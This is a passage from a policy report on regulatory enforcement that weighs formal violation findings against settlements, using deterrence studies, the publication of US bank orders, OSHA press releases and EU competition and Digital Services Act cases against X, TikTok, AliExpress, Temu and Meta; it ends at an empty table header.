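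The study also illustrates the selection effect. In the simplest analysis, mills that had received either an inspection or a formal action without a fine were significantly more likely to violate their limits the following year. The likely explanation is that regulators paid more attention to mills with problems, not that orders and inspections caused pollution. Shimshack and Ward then used changes over time in how regulators treated each mill, and corrected for inspections that targeted likely violators. In this analysis, orders were no longer associated with more violations, and inspections were followed by fewer violations.

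The main weakness is the small number of fines. Only eight of the 23 state and federal authorities imposed any, and the estimated effect ranged from 31 to 75 percent across states. A regulator that starts to impose fines may also become stricter in ways the data do not record. Mills might also have hidden violations in their reports. If they usually did, they might have reported more violations when an inspector was present, but there was no significant increase.

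### Which companies should face the harshest penalties

Regulators tend to treat frequent violators more harshly. In *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, Shimshack and Ward (2018) asked whether this approach prevents the most violations. They again studied water pollution, and compared stronger penalties with weaker ones rather than formal findings with settlements.

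Their argument depends on what it costs a regulator to keep a threat believable. If *P* is the expected penalty for a violation, *V* is the number of violations a company commits and *c* is the regulator's cost for each dollar of penalty, then:

cost of maintaining the threat = *c* × *P* × *V*

Suppose the expected penalty is $10,000 per violation and each dollar of penalty costs the regulator 50 cents in staff time, negotiations and appeals. Maintaining the threat costs $5,000 a year against a factory that commits one violation a year and $50,000 against a factory that commits ten, because the regulator has to carry out the threat more often.

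Frequent violators responded more strongly in absolute terms when penalties increased, but not enough to offset the higher cost of enforcement. An extra dollar of enforcement prevented more than ten times as many violations when regulators spent it on infrequent violators. Regulators that are lenient with companies with good records and reserve their resources for the worst offenders may therefore be missing violations they could prevent at low cost. The size of this effect depends on the assumption that the regulator's costs rise in proportion to the penalty, but a contested case might cost nearly the same whatever the amount at stake. The paper also does not estimate whether a settlement could maintain the same deterrent threat at lower cost.

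### Letting regulators tailor the penalty

A settlement lets a regulator adapt the remedy to the company. Kang and Silveira (2021), in *Understanding Disparities in Punishment*, estimated the value of this kind of discretion by comparing regulators' actual practice with simulated rules that limited it. They used all recorded violations and penalties at California's domestic wastewater treatment plants from 2000 to 2014. The plants could accept a penalty, negotiate a settlement or dispute the penalty at a hearing, but the study did not compare these outcomes.

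In one study, researchers modeled plants that know what compliance would cost them and a regulator that can only estimate it. The regulator announces a schedule of penalties, and each plant decides how much effort to put into complying. The researchers measured how plants respond using a period in the mid-2000s when California made enforcement stricter. Average penalties rose and violations became less frequent, with little sign that the cost of compliance had changed.

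They then simulated a single penalty schedule for every plant and, separately, a fixed penalty for each violation. Either rule would reduce violations by about 6 percent on average but increase total penalties. If the state used a fixed penalty per violation just to maintain the existing level of compliance, plants would pay 10 percent more in penalties. A single schedule would also lead to more violations at plants where compliance mattered most, such as those that posed a high threat to water quality.

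Discretion can also hide weak enforcement. Kang and Silveira simulated a regulator that valued clean water highly and faced almost no burden in imposing penalties. In the simulation, violations fell by half and penalties rose by 77 percent. They treat this drop as an upper limit on the violations that corruption or lack of effort might explain, since a reasonable regulator may have good grounds for being less strict.

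These predictions come from a model, so they depend on its assumptions about what plant operators know and what regulators want. They support tailored penalties, but not necessarily settlements, because an agency can also tailor the penalty in a formal determination. In California, for example, the regional water board changed the amount its staff had proposed in 24 percent of penalty cases from 2009 to 2015.

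### Cooperative and coercive regulators

Researchers have also studied the relationship between a regulator and a company over several years. *Coercive vs. cooperative enforcement* (Earnhart and Glicksman, 2015) surveyed US chemical factories that discharged wastewater between 1999 and 2001. It compared more cooperative relationships with more coercive ones, whether or not a case had ended in a finding or a settlement.

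Of 1,003 factories, 267 completed most of the survey, and 215 gave enough information for the full analysis. The researchers scored each factory's relationship with its regulator from 0 to 7. A factory earned a point, for instance, if it called the relationship generally cooperative, said the regulator always treated it fairly, or usually dealt with the same official. Each additional point was associated with about 24 percent more self-audits, which are checks a factory carries out on its own compliance. The association held after the researchers accounted for recent inspections and enforcement actions.

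A self-audit is not the same as compliance, although Earnhart and Glicksman cite other research in which factories that audited more often complied better with their discharge limits. The sample also included little coercion. About 97 percent of the factories called their relationship with regulators generally cooperative, and only about 2 percent scored 3 or lower. The results therefore mostly compare very cooperative relationships with slightly less cooperative ones, and provide little evidence about what happens when a regulator takes a company to court.

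Frequent audits may also improve a factory's relationship with its regulator, which would reverse the supposed cause and effect. The researchers tested for this using factors that should affect the relationship but not the audits, such as how long the state had run its own permit programme. They found no sign of reverse causation, but the sample of 215 factories may have been too small to detect it.

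Related studies are less consistent. *Extent of Cooperative Enforcement* (Earnhart and Glicksman, 2015) found that stable, good-quality relationships were associated with more audits, but completely fair treatment was associated with fewer. *Effect of Cooperative Enforcement Strategies on Wastewater Management* (Raff and Earnhart, 2018) found that greater cooperation made the more severe forms of enforcement less effective. These results can both be true if cooperation helps in ordinary times but leads companies to take threats less seriously. This would be a problem for Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, which relies on both cooperation and threats.

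Older studies of actual compliance tend to support stricter enforcement. Earnhart and Glicksman describe a 1995 study by Harrison, who found significantly lower compliance at pulp and paper mills in Canada, where regulators mostly cooperated with companies, than in the United States. In the same year, Burby concluded that the best state programmes against soil erosion and sediment pollution in urban areas tended to be highly coercive. Andreen, writing in 2007, found that compliance among large US polluters stayed flat while many states replaced some of their traditional enforcement with cooperation. Countries and states differ in many other ways, so none of these studies isolates the effect of the regulator's style.

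Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied when companies keep their promises to regulate themselves. In a 2010 study of US industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act, they found that facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them closely and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through. The study compared facilities that made such promises with facilities that did not, rather than settlements with formal findings. However, companies usually make the promises in a settlement because they face a threat, and many have poor records. On this evidence, a regulator that settles should not expect the same results as one that receives a voluntary promise, and should keep checking that the company complies.

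### How managers respond to threats and persuasion

Simpson, Garner and Gibbs interviewed a dozen inspectors, analysed company records of water pollution and enforcement, and asked managers how they would act in hypothetical situations for *Why Do Corporations Obey Environmental Law?* (2007), a study funded by the US Justice Department. They compared punishment with persuasion, so they did not compare formal violation findings with settlements.

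The company records contained little evidence that either strategy prevented repeat violations. Companies with the worst records received more inspections and sanctions, but these had little effect on whether they reoffended. Formal legal sanctions did, however, substantially affect what managers said they would do, as did appeals to their ethics and effective compliance systems inside the company.

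Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies*, reported on two groups of business managers who read scenarios about two types of environmental offence. Credible legal sanctions were among the strongest influences on whether managers said they would break the law. So were the managers' views of how likely people who mattered to them in the company were to find out, and how severe the consequences would be. An earlier study cited in the article found that formal punishment mattered less once researchers accounted for informal consequences.

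Scenarios have an advantage over company records because a researcher can change one detail, such as the risk of punishment, and leave the rest of the story the same. Regulators do not choose which managers face a severe threat, so the usual selection effect does not arise. Researchers can also use scenarios to record intentions to commit offences that no regulator would detect.

However, scenario surveys measure what people say they would do. A manager may want to appear law-abiding, and won't lose a bonus or a customer by choosing the legal option in a survey. Real decisions often involve several people, and the person who decides may know little about the regulator. A scenario also draws the manager's attention to the threat of a penalty. In Shimshack and Ward's data on paper mills, regulators issued only about one fine for every 18 violations. Managers may respond strongly to a believable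 threat in a scenario but ignore the weak one they usually face.

### Agreement, conflict and selection

Fines had a large effect in the paper mill study, while sanctions had almost none in the company records, perhaps partly because the two measured different things. Simpson and colleagues examined whether a sanction changed the company that received it, whereas most of the effect that Shimshack and Ward found was on all the mills in a state. Simpson and colleagues add in their 2013 article that studies of individual factories show deterrence more consistently than studies of whole companies. A company may own dozens of factories, so an improvement at one can easily be hard to detect in the company's total.

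Studies of this kind may miss some of what persuasion achieves, because fines and formal orders are probably recorded more completely than phone calls and informal advice. Inspectors told Simpson and colleagues about both cooperative and punitive work, but only some of it entered official records, and even less reached the national database the researchers used. Shimshack and Ward used the same database.

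The evidence is more consistent that a credible sanction matters. Fines reduced violations at paper mills, managers took legal threats seriously, and facilities kept their promises more often under close surveillance. But these results concern the threat of being penalized or caught, and none separates the effect of a formal finding from the effect of the penalty's size. They therefore don't show whether a settlement with a large fine deters as well as a finding with the same fine.

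Selection could explain some of the results much more easily than others.

| Study | How selection could affect the result | How much it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Shirley | Prosecutors may offer agreements without a conviction to companies they expect to reform | Possibly all of the difference in new crimes; less clearly the difference in accounting misconduct |
| Lund and Sarin | Large companies have more opportunities to offend and to get caught | Much of the link between size and repeat offending |
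| Shimshack and Ward (2005) | Regulators may impose fines when they are also becoming stricter in other ways | Some of the effect of fines, but probably not the similar fall at mills that paid no fine |
| Kang and Silveira | Regulators adjust penalties to each plant's circumstances | Less than in a simple comparison, because the model includes this choice |
| Earnhart and Glicksman | Well-run factories may audit more and have better relationships | Possibly all of the link between cooperation and audits |
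| Simpson and colleagues (company records) | The worst companies receive the most sanctions | Possibly enough to hide a real deterrent effect |
| Simpson and colleagues (scenarios) | Managers who agree to take part may differ from those who do not | Little of the response to changes within the scenarios |

The way prosecutors select companies for agreements without a conviction can bias the results in either direction. The agreements probably look more effective than they are if prosecutors are good at spotting companies that will reform. But if prosecutors offer them mainly to companies that are too large or important to convict, the agreements will look less effective than they are, because large companies reoffend more often. Prosecutors do not publish their reasons for choosing one kind of settlement over another, so researchers cannot tell from the data which bias is stronger.

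The studies also leave some of the theoretical predictions untested. None rated how demanding each order was, so they cannot confirm or refute Fiss's point that agreed orders impose a lighter burden. The paper mill study supports the prediction that companies learn from what happens to others. It cannot show whether they learn more from a finding than from a settlement, because it did not separate fines companies agreed to from fines they fought.

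A better test would use something that affects whether a case ends in a formal finding or a settlement but is unrelated to the company. Shimshack and Ward did this for inspections by using the inspection rate at other mills to predict inspections at each mill, because a regulator's general level of activity should not depend on problems at one plant. A similar study of settlements could look for agencies that lost lawyers or judges and had to settle cases they would otherwise have fought. It would have to account for the weaker threat companies face when an agency is short of lawyers, which could change the terms of settlements as well as their number.

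## Natural experiments: what changes when enforcement is made public

A change in disclosure law comes closer to a fair test of publicity's effect than most enforcement records do, because lawmakers don't make it with any one company in mind. Sanctions are usually announced when they are imposed, so if a bank loses customers after a regulator's order, they may have left because of the order, the news, or the bad loans that led to the order. These causes would be easier to separate if regulators issued orders in secret until a certain date and similar orders in public afterwards. If deposits fell by 4 percent after the secret orders and by 10 percent after the public ones, publicity would account for the other 6 percentage points, provided nothing else that mattered to depositors changed at the same time.

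Economists have studied in detail two natural experiments in which enforcement was made public: a 1989 US law on bank orders and a 2009 policy on press releases about dangerous workplaces.

### Bank orders before and after 1989

US bank regulators have issued enforcement orders since 1966. An order usually follows an inspection of the bank and might require it to raise more capital or manage its loans better. For more than 20 years regulators did not publish these orders when they issued them. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many banks, proposed publishing them in 1985. Banks warned that publication could cause runs, and only 57 of the 768 comment letters supported the plan. In August 1989 Congress required publication anyway, in the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act.

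In *Observing Enforcement*, Kleymenova and Tomy (2022) compared enforcement before and after the law, so they had to find orders that had been secret. The law made regulators publish the end of an order as well as its start, so when a bank's secret order was still in force in August 1989, the public notice of its termination later gave the original date. The researchers also collected some orders from 1983 and 1984 in the National Archives.

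After the law, regulators issued more orders, intervened sooner and relied more on publicly visible signals, such as a bank's reported capital and bad loans. The figures below are approximate because they come from drafts of 2019 and 2020, and some changed between the two. The 2020 draft, as summarised by Chicago Booth, Tomy's business school, compared a bank at the 75th percentile for bad loans and similar assets with one at the 25th. The worse bank was 1.48 times as likely to receive an order before the law and 1.75 times as likely after it. In the earlier draft, Kleymenova and Tomy (2019), *Regulators’ Disclosure Decisions*, these figures were 1.27 and 1.81. That draft also found that well-capitalised and poorly capitalised banks were almost equally likely to receive an order before the law, but afterwards a well-capitalised bank was only 0.55 times as likely to receive one as a poorly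 capitalised bank.

After orders were made public, they became 46 percent longer and required 5.5 more years of education to understand. They also contained more boilerplate, so the public did not necessarily learn more from the extra length. Where newspapers had a higher circulation, regulators became 40 percent more likely to issue an order and acted 31 percent faster than when orders were secret.

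Depositors reacted too. In the 2019 draft, total deposits fell by between 3.2 and 7 percent more after a public order than after a secret one, a comparison that isolates the effect of publicity. The draft also reports a 25 percent fall in uninsured deposits, which customers can lose if the bank fails. That figure compares banks under public orders with similar banks under no order, so it also includes the effects of the order itself and of the bank's own troubles. Local newspapers covered about a tenth of the orders, and deposits fell further at those banks, though editors may have picked the banks in the worst trouble.

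Enforcement orders are meant to improve banks' capital and asset quality, and both improved more under public orders than under secret ones. But the 2020 draft estimated that banks under public orders were also 36 to 45 percent more likely to fail, and that they failed nearly nine months earlier.

The result on failure needs the most caution. A bank that received a secret order in 1986 and collapsed in 1988 would have left no public termination notice, so the data would understate how often banks failed under secret orders. The archive orders cover only two of the earlier years. Orders that regulators lifted before August 1989 are also missing, which could inflate the 2019 draft's estimate that a bank was five times as likely to receive an order once orders were public. In that draft, Kleymenova and Tomy limited this problem by going back only about four years, because most orders take two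 to four years to resolve.

### The savings-and-loan crisis as a rival explanation

Congress passed the 1989 law because many savings and loan associations, also called thrifts, had failed at great cost to taxpayers. According to the Minneapolis Fed, Congress and the public blamed the failures partly on misconduct by insiders, and the law gave regulators new powers to prevent a repeat. The same part of the act that required publication also increased civil penalties and widened regulators' powers to remove bank officials. Either these stronger tools or public anger about past leniency could have led regulators to issue more orders, and to issue them earlier, even if the orders had stayed secret.

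In the 2019 draft, the researchers replaced the years just after the law with 1994 to mid-1998, when the crisis had passed, and found similar results. The published paper also examined competition from thrifts and found that it did not explain the changes. But in 1991 Congress passed another law, which required regulators to act when a bank's capital fell below set levels. This could explain part of the closer link between capital and orders in the later period.

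The newspaper comparison is more persuasive. The crisis and the new penalties gave regulators reasons to be stricter everywhere, but no obvious reason to be stricter where more newspapers circulated. The crisis could explain that pattern only if it hit banks in those counties harder in ways the financial data do not record. It is therefore fairly likely that publicity changed what regulators did, but the size of the change is much less certain.

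Publicity also does not guarantee that a regulator will stay strict. Bank orders are still public, but the Federal Reserve's formal actions have fallen by about half since the COVID-19 pandemic, according to a Brookings Institution study by Aaron Klein and Cameron Connell, as reported by Banking Dive.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator, can inspect only a small share of workplaces. In 2016, it and its state counterparts carried out 75,000 inspections, covering less than 1 percent of the 8 million workplaces they regulate. In May 2009, OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications.

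Johnson (2020) used this threshold in *Regulation by Shaming* to measure the effect of publicity. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty probably resembles one with a $39,000 penalty, but is more likely to appear in the local paper. Comparing cases just above and just below a cutoff is called a regression discontinuity design. The design would fail if companies could keep their penalties just below the cutoff, but OSHA had not announced the policy publicly. OSHA staff knew the cutoff and could in principle have raised a penalty slightly to exceed it, but workplaces on either side had similar records of past inspections and violations, which makes this less of a concern.

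Johnson looked mainly at other workplaces, those in the same sector within 5 kilometres of the one that OSHA had penalised. Over the next three years, inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection if the original penalty was just above the cutoff. OSHA's offices did not follow the rule strictly, so crossing the line raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. The effect of the release itself is therefore larger:

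0.40 fewer violations ÷ 0.24 = about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection

The average was 2.3 violations, so this is a fall of 73 percent. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations. The estimates in Johnson's *Online Appendix* show that the effect weakens with distance but does not vanish. Each row includes the workplaces in the rows above it.

| Distance from the publicised workplace | Average violations per inspection | Fall after a press release | Percentage fall |
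|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 km | 2.3 | 1.7 | 73% |
| Up to 10 km | 2.3 | 0.8 | 37% |
| Up to 25 km | 2.2 | 0.8 | 37% |
| Up to 50 km | 2.2 | 0.7 | 30% |

Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to achieve as much as one press release. An inspection typically reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48 percent, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), whereas a press release can influence many workplaces at once. The figure of 210 is less reliable than the 73 percent fall in violations. Johnson's 2017 draft found the same fall but equated a release with "at least 40" inspections, so the conversion depends heavily on the method used.

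Nearby workplaces also had fewer inspections set off by a death or another very serious accident. These accidents are much harder to hide than violations, which suggests that employers weren't just getting better at hiding violations. To check whether the press releases had changed which workplaces OSHA inspected, Johnson looked only at inspections that OSHA had planned in advance. Penalties fell by nearly as much, although that estimate is less certain.

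The evidence that publicity improved the named company's own compliance is weaker. Inspectors later found fewer violations at workplaces just above the cutoff, but when Johnson left out inspections prompted by complaints, referrals or accidents, the difference was smaller and could easily have been due to chance. As with fines on paper mills in Shimshack and Ward's study, most of the clear benefit came from general deterrence.

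Nearby workplaces improved after a press release only in areas where unions were strong, whether Johnson measured this by past unionisation or by state labour law. This is probably because workers with bargaining power can use a press release to demand safer conditions. Customers can react too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked, gives the example of a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after an OSHA press release. A former head of OSHA also recalled company lawyers saying that their clients feared the press release more than the fine.

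### Publicity is separate from legal form

Neither study compares findings with settlements. Kleymenova and Tomy's sample includes both orders that regulators could impose and consent orders and written agreements that banks accepted, and the 1989 law made both kinds public. OSHA issued its press releases when it set the penalty, before the employer had contested or settled the case. In Johnson's comparison, inspectors had found violations and set penalties on both sides of the cutoff, and the main difference was whether the public heard about them.

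Either legal form can be public or private:

| | Public | Wholly or partly private |
|---|---|---|
| Formal determination | CPSC's decision against Amazon | A decision with important facts redacted |
| Negotiated settlement | A bank's consent order after 1989 | A bank's consent order before 1989 |

Food safety shows more directly how publishing a finding differs from only making it. The US Department of Agriculture tests chicken carcasses for *Salmonella*. From May 2006, it put each slaughterhouse in one of three categories, based on how many of 51 samples tested positive, and told only the company. In March 2008, it began naming the plants in the two worse categories on its website. The tests and cutoffs stayed the same, but Bovay (2020), in *Moral hazard under discrete information disclosure*, found that the share of positive samples fell by about 55 percent. While the categories were still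 private, results had got worse at plants that failed to meet a cutoff.

These categories are ratings, which carry less legal weight than a formal determination. The 55 percent figure comes from a before-and-after comparison at a single date, so other changes in the industry around March 2008 could have contributed. Bovay notes that stricter requirements from private buyers may have driven improvements over the longer term as much as government standards did. Still, this result and Johnson's both suggest that a finding only the company knows about gives it much less reason to improve.

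A well-publicised settlement could therefore deter other companies more than a violation finding that few people read. A company may even change its product under public pressure alone, as happened with the chatbot Grok. But a settlement usually gives the regulator less to publish about the facts and who was at fault. The regulator can partly make up for this by insisting on a detailed statement of facts, though the company will probably want something in return.

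A study of legal form would need the opposite design from these three, comparing equally prominent announcements of findings and settlements for similar violations.

### What publicity costs

Bad publicity can cause the bank failure that the regulator wanted to prevent. Kleymenova and Tomy cite Anbil's research on the Great Depression, when depositors withdrew money after learning that their bank had borrowed from the central bank. In a later project, *Disclosure of Supervisory Actions and Deposit Volatility*, they found that money leaving a bank under a public order mostly went to neighbouring banks and came back in the years after the order ended. A bank that can survive the loss may therefore recover. But money now moves much faster than in 1989. Ahmed and King note that Silicon Valley Bank lost more than 25 percent of its deposits in one day in March 2023, although a general loss of confidence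 caused that run, not a newly published order.

A bank that is bound to fail has less time to lose money if it closes nine months sooner, but a bank that could have recovered may fail because its depositors left. Product makers face a milder version of this problem. Regulators usually want customers to stop buying a dangerous product, but a small company that loses most of its sales may be unable to pay for a recall.

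Publicity can also distort a regulator's priorities. Bank regulators became quicker to act where more newspapers circulated, and gave more weight to problems that outsiders could see. If they gave less weight to their own examiners' findings as a result, they may have missed dangers that never appear in a bank's public accounts. The extra boilerplate may have been meant to protect them from criticism. Regulators can also avoid publicity by using informal measures, such as a memorandum of understanding, instead of a formal order. Fissel, Jacewitz and colleagues (2018) point out in *Supervisory Discipline and Bank Capital Management* that informal actions far outnumber formal ones, so the public sees only a small part of what bank regulators do.

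Companies may tell regulators less if they expect the information to become public. Kleymenova and Tomy cite a theoretical argument by Leitner that banks facing this risk will be less willing to cooperate. Their study and Johnson's show what happened after publicity, but neither measured how much companies told regulators beforehand. The danger is greatest where a regulator depends on companies to report their own problems, which is a reason for CPSC to keep early hazard reports confidential. AI developers have another reason to want confidentiality because attackers could use details of a security weakness.

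A public list with a fixed cutoff creates a different problem, because companies can do just enough to meet the cutoff. Bovay found that under one version of the *Salmonella* policy, plants relaxed their efforts once they were sure of staying off the list. When the department tightened the standard in 2011, plants with middling records tended to improve, but those with poor records got worse, and the overall share of positive samples more than doubled.

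## How long each route takes in European competition and platform cases

The European Commission can close the same kind of case with either a finding or a settlement, so its records allow a closer comparison than most. It has had this choice in competition law since May 2004 and now also has it in cases against large online platforms. But companies influence which route a case takes, because the Commission can accept commitments only if a company offers them.

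### Two ways to end a competition case

Under Article 7 of Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main competition enforcement law, the Commission sends the company a statement of objections, which describes the suspected infringement and the evidence. After the company has seen the file and responded, the Commission consults national competition authorities and decides. If it finds an infringement, it can order the company to stop, require changes to the company's conduct or structure, and impose a fine. The company can challenge the decision in the EU courts.

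Article 9 lets the company end this process with an offer:

1. The Commission tells the company its preliminary concerns.
2. The company offers commitments meant to remove them.
3. Outsiders comment on the offer, a stage that lawyers call the market test. If competitors or customers point out serious gaps, the company can improve its offer or the Commission can return to Article 7.
4. The Commission makes the commitments binding, often for a fixed period, and closes the case.
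5. If the company breaks a commitment, the Commission can penalise it by proving only the broken promise, not the original infringement.
6. The Commission can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments, if the facts change materially, or if the company supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

Commitments are not meant for cases where the Commission intends to impose a fine, so they are unsuitable for secret cartels. In other cases they quickly became common. Schweitzer found in *Commitment Decisions under Art. 9 of Regulation 1/2003* that they made up roughly half of the Commission's non-cartel decisions in the years after May 2004. By one count in Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Has the Commission kicked its addiction to commitments decisions* (2016), more than 90 percent of non-cartel cases from 2008 to early 2013 ended in commitments.

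### Durations and delays

The Commission took around four years on average to reach a formal decision after registering a competition case, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The Commission's EU merger control and antitrust proceedings* (2020). Several cases took up to eight years. From 2010 to 2019 the Commission issued 118 decisions, including prohibitions and commitment decisions.

The four-year average combines the two routes, so it cannot show which is faster. Separate averages could also mislead, because findings would look slow partly due to cartel cases, which took longer than four years on average and are almost never suitable for commitments.

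Failed negotiations also distort the comparison, as they do in CPSC's cases. The auditors found that some companies prolonged proceedings by proposing ineffective commitments. Others took four to eight months, and sometimes up to a year and a half, to answer requests for information.

A hypothetical example shows how much failed talks could matter. Suppose successful talks end a case in 12 months, while a finding takes 30 months. If the talks fail, the Commission starts work on the finding 12 months late and finishes in month 42. If *p* is the share of talks that succeed, the average length of a case that begins with talks is:

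12*p* + 42(1 − *p*) = 42 − 30*p* months

Trying talks first therefore saves time on average only if they succeed in more than 40 percent of cases. If they succeed in 70 percent, the average is 21 months, nine months less than going straight to a finding. But published figures would show a gap of 30 months, with commitments taking 12 months and findings 42, because the time for findings would include the months lost in failed talks. The Commission could reduce that loss by continuing to build its case during the talks.

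Interim measures could limit the harm during a long case, but the Commission did not use them under Regulation 1/2003 until October 2019. It feared that having to prove irreparable harm would slow the main case. The auditors noted that competitors could lose much of their turnover or leave the market in the meantime.

Much less is known about whether the remedies worked. The auditors sampled 37 competition cases and concluded that, where the Commission had opened formal proceedings, its prohibition or commitment decision addressed the problem it had identified. They were judging whether the remedy fitted the problem, not how it affected prices or competition several years later. The Commission did not regularly measure those effects, and it had not evaluated whether its fines deterred other companies.

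### The finding against X

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, gives the Commission a similar choice. It can find that a very large platform broke the rules and fine it up to 6 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover, or it can make the company's commitments binding. If the finding concerns the special duties of very large platforms, the company must also submit an action plan. The European Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, gives an opinion on the plan, and the Commission decides whether to accept the plan. The formal route can therefore include negotiation over the remedy after the finding.

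The Commission issued its first finding under the DSA against X, formerly Twitter. Before Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, a blue checkmark meant that Twitter had verified who was behind an account. X sold the same badge to subscribers and continued to call them "verified". The Commission also objected to X's advertising repository, the searchable public ad record that the law requires, and to the obstacles X created for researchers seeking public data.

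The dates in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) make it possible to see where the time went.

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Commission opens proceedings | 18 December 2023 | – |
| Commission issues preliminary findings | 12 July 2024 | 7 months |
| X replies | 26 September 2024 | 2.5 months |
| Commission finds three breaches and fines X €120 million | 5 December 2025 | 14 months |

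More than half of the two years came after X had submitted its defence. X had obtained extensions that moved its deadline by only seven weeks, from 9 August to 26 September 2024. In February 2025, X asked for prompt feedback and a chance to discuss any remaining concerns. The Commission answered two days later that it was still investigating and was available to talk. X's changes to its corporate structure that spring led to another request for information in June, which may have added some work.

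From 18 May to 23 September 2025, X displayed a banner explaining its checkmark policy, but stopped more than two months before the decision. The banner was meant to show that the alleged infringement had ended, according to a person quoted in Insurance Journal's *Musk’s X Aims to Soothe EU Regulators With Blue Check Disclaimer* (2025).

The decision gave X 60 working days to tell the Commission what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to address the other two breaches, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. X appealed in February 2026. It still submitted remedies for the checkmark in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says* (2026). By late May it had begun to call subscribers "Premium" instead of "verified" in the European Economic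 Area. European users also saw a notice that people could buy the badge, according to ID.nl's *X communiceert in Europa nu duidelijk dat je blauwe vinkjes kunt kopen*.

On its help page, X attributes the new label to the Commission's decision, although it also tells users that "it's business as usual". The reason a company changed its product is rarely this clear. X's earlier, temporary banner appeared while the company still faced a possible fine, so the finding produced a longer-lasting change than the threat of one.

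The new label addresses only part of the problem. X also makes subscribers' replies more visible. The Commission criticised this as a way to "pay for reach", as Fabbri (2026) notes in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*. X's human reviewers had spent an average of only 53 to 79 seconds on each application for verified status. Samyn and Rossetti (July 2026) argued in *Renting credibility*, on behalf of the European consumer organisation BEUC, that scammers could still exploit the badge and that X should change how its algorithm treats the badge.

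The other two breaches took longer to address. On 15 June the Board found X's proposed changes partly adequate but the whole plan insufficient because its audit arrangements were insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan a month later, after clarifying several points that X had to consider, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X promised a faster advertising repository with better search, free data access for eligible researchers, and terms that no longer forbid those researchers from collecting public data automatically.

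X has until mid-January 2027 to make these changes, two and a half years after the preliminary findings. It must then have an outside auditor check them and submit the audit report within another six months (Pala, 2026, *EU Commission accepts X action plan to address bloc's digital rules breaches*). As of early December 2026, X had changed the checkmark's label, and the rest was not yet due. Its appeal was to continue despite the plan (The Star, 2026, *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations*). By July 2026, the Commission had not finished the rest of its 2023 investigation and had opened a separate one into the chatbot Grok.

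By the end of March 2026, almost four months after issuing its decision against X, the Commission had still not published it, although formal findings are supposed to give the public more information than settlements do. The US House Judiciary Committee, whose Republican majority opposed the fine, released the decision in January 2026. *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026) reports that when the research group EU DisinfoLab asked for the document, the Commission replied that publishing it "could jeopardize the willingness of undertakings to cooperate". The Commission also would not say whether X had paid the fine or provided a financial guarantee.

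### Commitments from TikTok, AliExpress and Meta

TikTok changed its service much faster. In April 2024 it launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, with a programme that rewarded users for watching videos and inviting friends. The Commission feared that the rewards could be addictive, especially for children, and that TikTok had not properly assessed this risk before the launch. On 22 April it opened proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the programme through an interim measure. TikTok suspended the programme itself two days later. It then committed to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around this commitment. The Commission made the commitment binding on 5 August, 105 days after opening the case.

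TikTok had already stopped the programme more than three months before the commitments made the change permanent. The threat of an interim measure probably explains that speed better than the settlement does. The remedy was also unusually easy, since TikTok had only just launched the programme and could switch it off without rebuilding its main app.

A second TikTok case is closer to the one against X because it also concerned an advertising repository. On the day the Commission fined X, it announced that TikTok had agreed to make its repository more transparent, according to the Law Society Gazette's *X's €120 million fine a first under DSA*. The Commission had opened TikTok's case on 19 February 2024, so the settlement took about 21 months, only two months less than the finding against X. The X case also covered the checkmark and researchers' access to data, which may have slowed it.

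AliExpress, an online marketplace, went through both routes. The Commission opened proceedings on 14 March 2024 and accepted the company's commitments on recommendations, advertising transparency and tracing sellers in June 2025. It continued to investigate how AliExpress assessed and reduced the risk of illegal products, and fined the company €550 million on 20 July 2026. Sellers had offered unsafe toys and potentially dangerous cosmetics, so this part of the case resembled an ordinary product safety case.

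According to Mondaq's *DSA Risk Assessment Failures*, the main problems were that AliExpress left illegal listings online for weeks after they were flagged, let penalised sellers keep trading, and did not realistically check whether it had enough moderators. The Commission counted the infringement only until June 2025, when it issued its preliminary findings, and reduced the fine partly for that reason. The end date may only mark the end of the period covered by the evidence, so it does not prove that AliExpress had fixed the problems by then.

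*EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission found the earlier commitments lacked specific, measurable targets and outside verification. A company can keep a vague promise to improve its systems without changing much of what customers see. X's action plan does include an outside audit, although the Board thought the arrangements for it were too weak.

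The Commission also fined Temu, another marketplace, €200 million in May 2026. Commission staff had bought products as mystery shoppers and found that many chargers failed basic safety tests and many baby toys posed medium to high safety risks, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Fines Temu €200 Million For Breaching The Digital Services Act*. Temu had broken the law by failing to assess these risks properly. The company had until 28 August to propose a remedy.

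The most recent settlement took the longest. On 30 November 2026, the Commission accepted commitments from Meta to make it easier for Facebook and Instagram users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. Meta must carry out the commitments within four months, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. They do not resolve a separate preliminary finding that Meta failed to protect users from scam advertisements, described in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*.

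| Case | Route | Opened | Closed | Months | When the service changed or must change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
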